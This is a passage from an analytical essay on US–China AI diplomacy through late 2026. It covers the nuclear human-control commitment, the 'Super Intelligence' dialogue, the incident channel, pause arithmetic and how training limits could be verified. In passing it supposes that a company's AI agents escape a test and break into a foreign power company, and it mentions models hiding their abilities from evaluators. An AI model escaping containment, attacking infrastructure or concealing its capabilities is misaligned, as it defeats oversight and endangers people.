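Neither country gave up much by making the Lima commitment. American policy had required human control since 2022, and neither government was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.

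Sixteen days later, Biden's Commerce Department extended its export controls to the memory that AI chips need. Biden was willing to negotiate about one military danger while trying to lengthen the American lead in chips. He did not offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese safety measures or ask Beijing to agree to slower AI development.

### From Paris to Shenzhen

Trump's administration at first withdrew from this kind of diplomacy. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. About 60 countries signed, including China. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security. The declaration had no binding limits that could have slowed American companies. A year later, in New Delhi, the United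 States signed a summit declaration that was also voluntary.

Talks with China resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to open a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). Nobody signed anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

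The two governments first held the dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's visit. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Some reports called it simply the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the chairs.

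Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and would hold its next exchange by November. They would also create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was more modest, saying the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", Mills reported. The dialogue had already met by then.

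It is less certain whether the dialogue has met again. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. UDN reported that they had confirmed a second session for 27 November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the White House could loosely claim to have met its own deadline, but their conversation does not replace a working session between officials who know how to test a model.

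The plan to compare testing practices was odd, because the White House had withheld its own testing framework from the American public. It could still be useful, though. If American evaluators have found a better way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, Chinese evaluators could use it without learning how to build a better model. Tests for biological or cyber weapons are harder to share, since attackers may learn from a realistic test what to look for.

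### Written commitments and oral accounts

The table separates what both governments put in writing from what only one side wrote or an official said aloud.

| Date | What the two sides are said to have agreed | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should cooperate | Declaration that both signed |
| May 2024 | Nothing specific | Separate statements |
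| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| May 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| September 2026 | To continue the dialogue | Written accounts from both governments |
| September 2026 | To create an incident channel | White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |
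| November 2026 | To create joint guardrails | Trump's remarks to the press |

A statement by one side can make an agreement seem firmer than it is. The White House wrote in September that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but days later a Chinese spokesperson still said "AI", as quoted in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This kind of disagreement would be harmful if it concerned when a machine may fire a weapon rather than just a name.

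In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent described the military understanding in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. If a person ordered an attack by 50 drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the rule about major operations but could break the rule about any military decisions.

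The broad version would also go beyond American policy, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. The administration therefore more likely meant the narrow version, which would require few changes from either military.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military agreement. The Chinese account quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His remark is consistent with what Bessent described but does not mention weapons. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons is narrower but a stronger commitment, because both governments published it and each can cite it to the other.

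Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, supported the aim of the Shenzhen understanding. He told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. He also thought experts had produced too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Turning the oral understanding into a usable written rule requires that kind of work.

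The incident channel needs definitions too. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt message would reduce that danger, but the United States can send one only if the company tells the government in time, and no federal rule required developers to report such a breach.

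A working channel would be worth having, and it would barely reduce the American lead in models, because a warning about an incident does not delay anyone's next model. Everything else the two countries had put in writing by December 2026 would also barely reduce the lead. Biden and Trump both pursued agreements that reduced the danger of a crisis, but neither offered to give up any of the lead in return for a slower race. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

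### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

Trump's officials objected to slowing down because China would keep going. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If American developers stop for a year and Chinese developers do not, the United States loses its lead and may lose the early warning that comes with it.

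The size of the loss depends on how fast China moves in the meantime. Let L be the American lead in models and D the total delay, both in months, and let r be China's speed during the delay as a fraction of its usual speed. The lead that remains is:

L − r × D

With an eight-month lead, the United States stays ahead after a one-year delay only if r is below two-thirds, and after a two-year delay only if r is below one-third. If the lead is only four months, the low end of the British institute's estimate, these limits fall to one-third and one-sixth. Developers can cause a one-year delay without stopping completely, by working at half speed for two years.

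China's progress would probably slow. Its developers would have no newer American models to copy, and the November rule on remote computing might set back the country's growth in computing power by just under five months. If Chinese models were delayed by the same amount, which is an optimistic assumption, an eight-month lead would grow to almost 13 months. That would barely cover the shorter of Amodei's two periods and would fall well short of two years.

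So the objection is sound against a long American pause that China does not join. It is much less convincing against a pause of a few weeks, and it does not apply in the same way to a pause that both countries observe. Trump did not distinguish between these cases when he refused to slow down in September, although Amodei's proposal included cooperation between governments.

### Terms from a position of strength

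People who favour a joint slowdown can reply that the leading country is best placed to propose it. The 2021 commission wanted the United States to cooperate with China "from a position of strength". Trump claimed to have entered his November trip from "a position of unmatched economic and diplomatic strength", KJZZ reported, and Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips. The United States could have sought limits on dangerous development by offering to license more chips or threatening to license fewer.

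Whether China would agree to a deal depends on the terms. If both countries stopped training larger models for a year, the American lead would stay at eight months, and China would be agreeing to remain second. If they instead set a ceiling at the level of today's best American model, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear within months. China therefore has more reason to accept the ceiling, while the United States has more reason to prefer the pause. A compromise might let China catch up partway in return for inspections.

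The proposal might also weaken the side that makes it. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had requested them out of fear that China was getting the upper hand in AI. They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. If Chinese negotiators believed Washington was afraid, they might wait for better terms. But the media and commentators may have been writing for a domestic audience, and China's continuing shortage of advanced chips gave Beijing a reason to bargain.

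### What each side assumes about verification

People who argue that slowing down would give China the lead usually assume that Beijing would refuse an agreement or break it undetected. Supporters of negotiation assume that inspectors would notice violations in time, but neither assumption holds for every kind of agreement.

A rule about military decisions is very hard to check. The 2021 commission argued that an inspector of autonomous weapons would need the code, and that even then an army could change it the next day. A limit on the largest training runs is easier to check because they need so much equipment. A run at the threshold in Biden's 2023 order takes about 100,000 H100 chips nearly a month. Based on power figures for similar chips, they would use roughly 125 megawatts before cooling. A government can find a data centre of that size from satellite images, its power supply and records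 of chip purchases.

Even after finding a data centre, inspectors would have to examine the chips' activity or the company's records, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A developer could also hide a training run more easily by using fewer chips for longer. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on computation would have to fall over time to remain effective.

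A lead makes imperfect verification more tolerable. If China secretly continued at full speed while American developers stopped, it would need eight months to erase an eight-month lead. If inspectors discovered the cheating after three months, the United States would still be five months ahead and could resume development. With a two-month lead, China would have overtaken it by then. This is a better argument that a lead allows caution than the claim that America can safely pause alone. It also favours offering China an agreement while the lead is large.

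In their remarks after Shenzhen, Trump and Bessent did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance. Trump had said only that the guardrails would be for "the two of us".

China would want to inspect American companies as well. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside each laboratory might help, since the evaluators would know which models a company was training and how fast. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies or the American government. They would probably ask to send their own, but the companies have spent years, with the government's encouragement, trying to keep Chinese agents away from their models.
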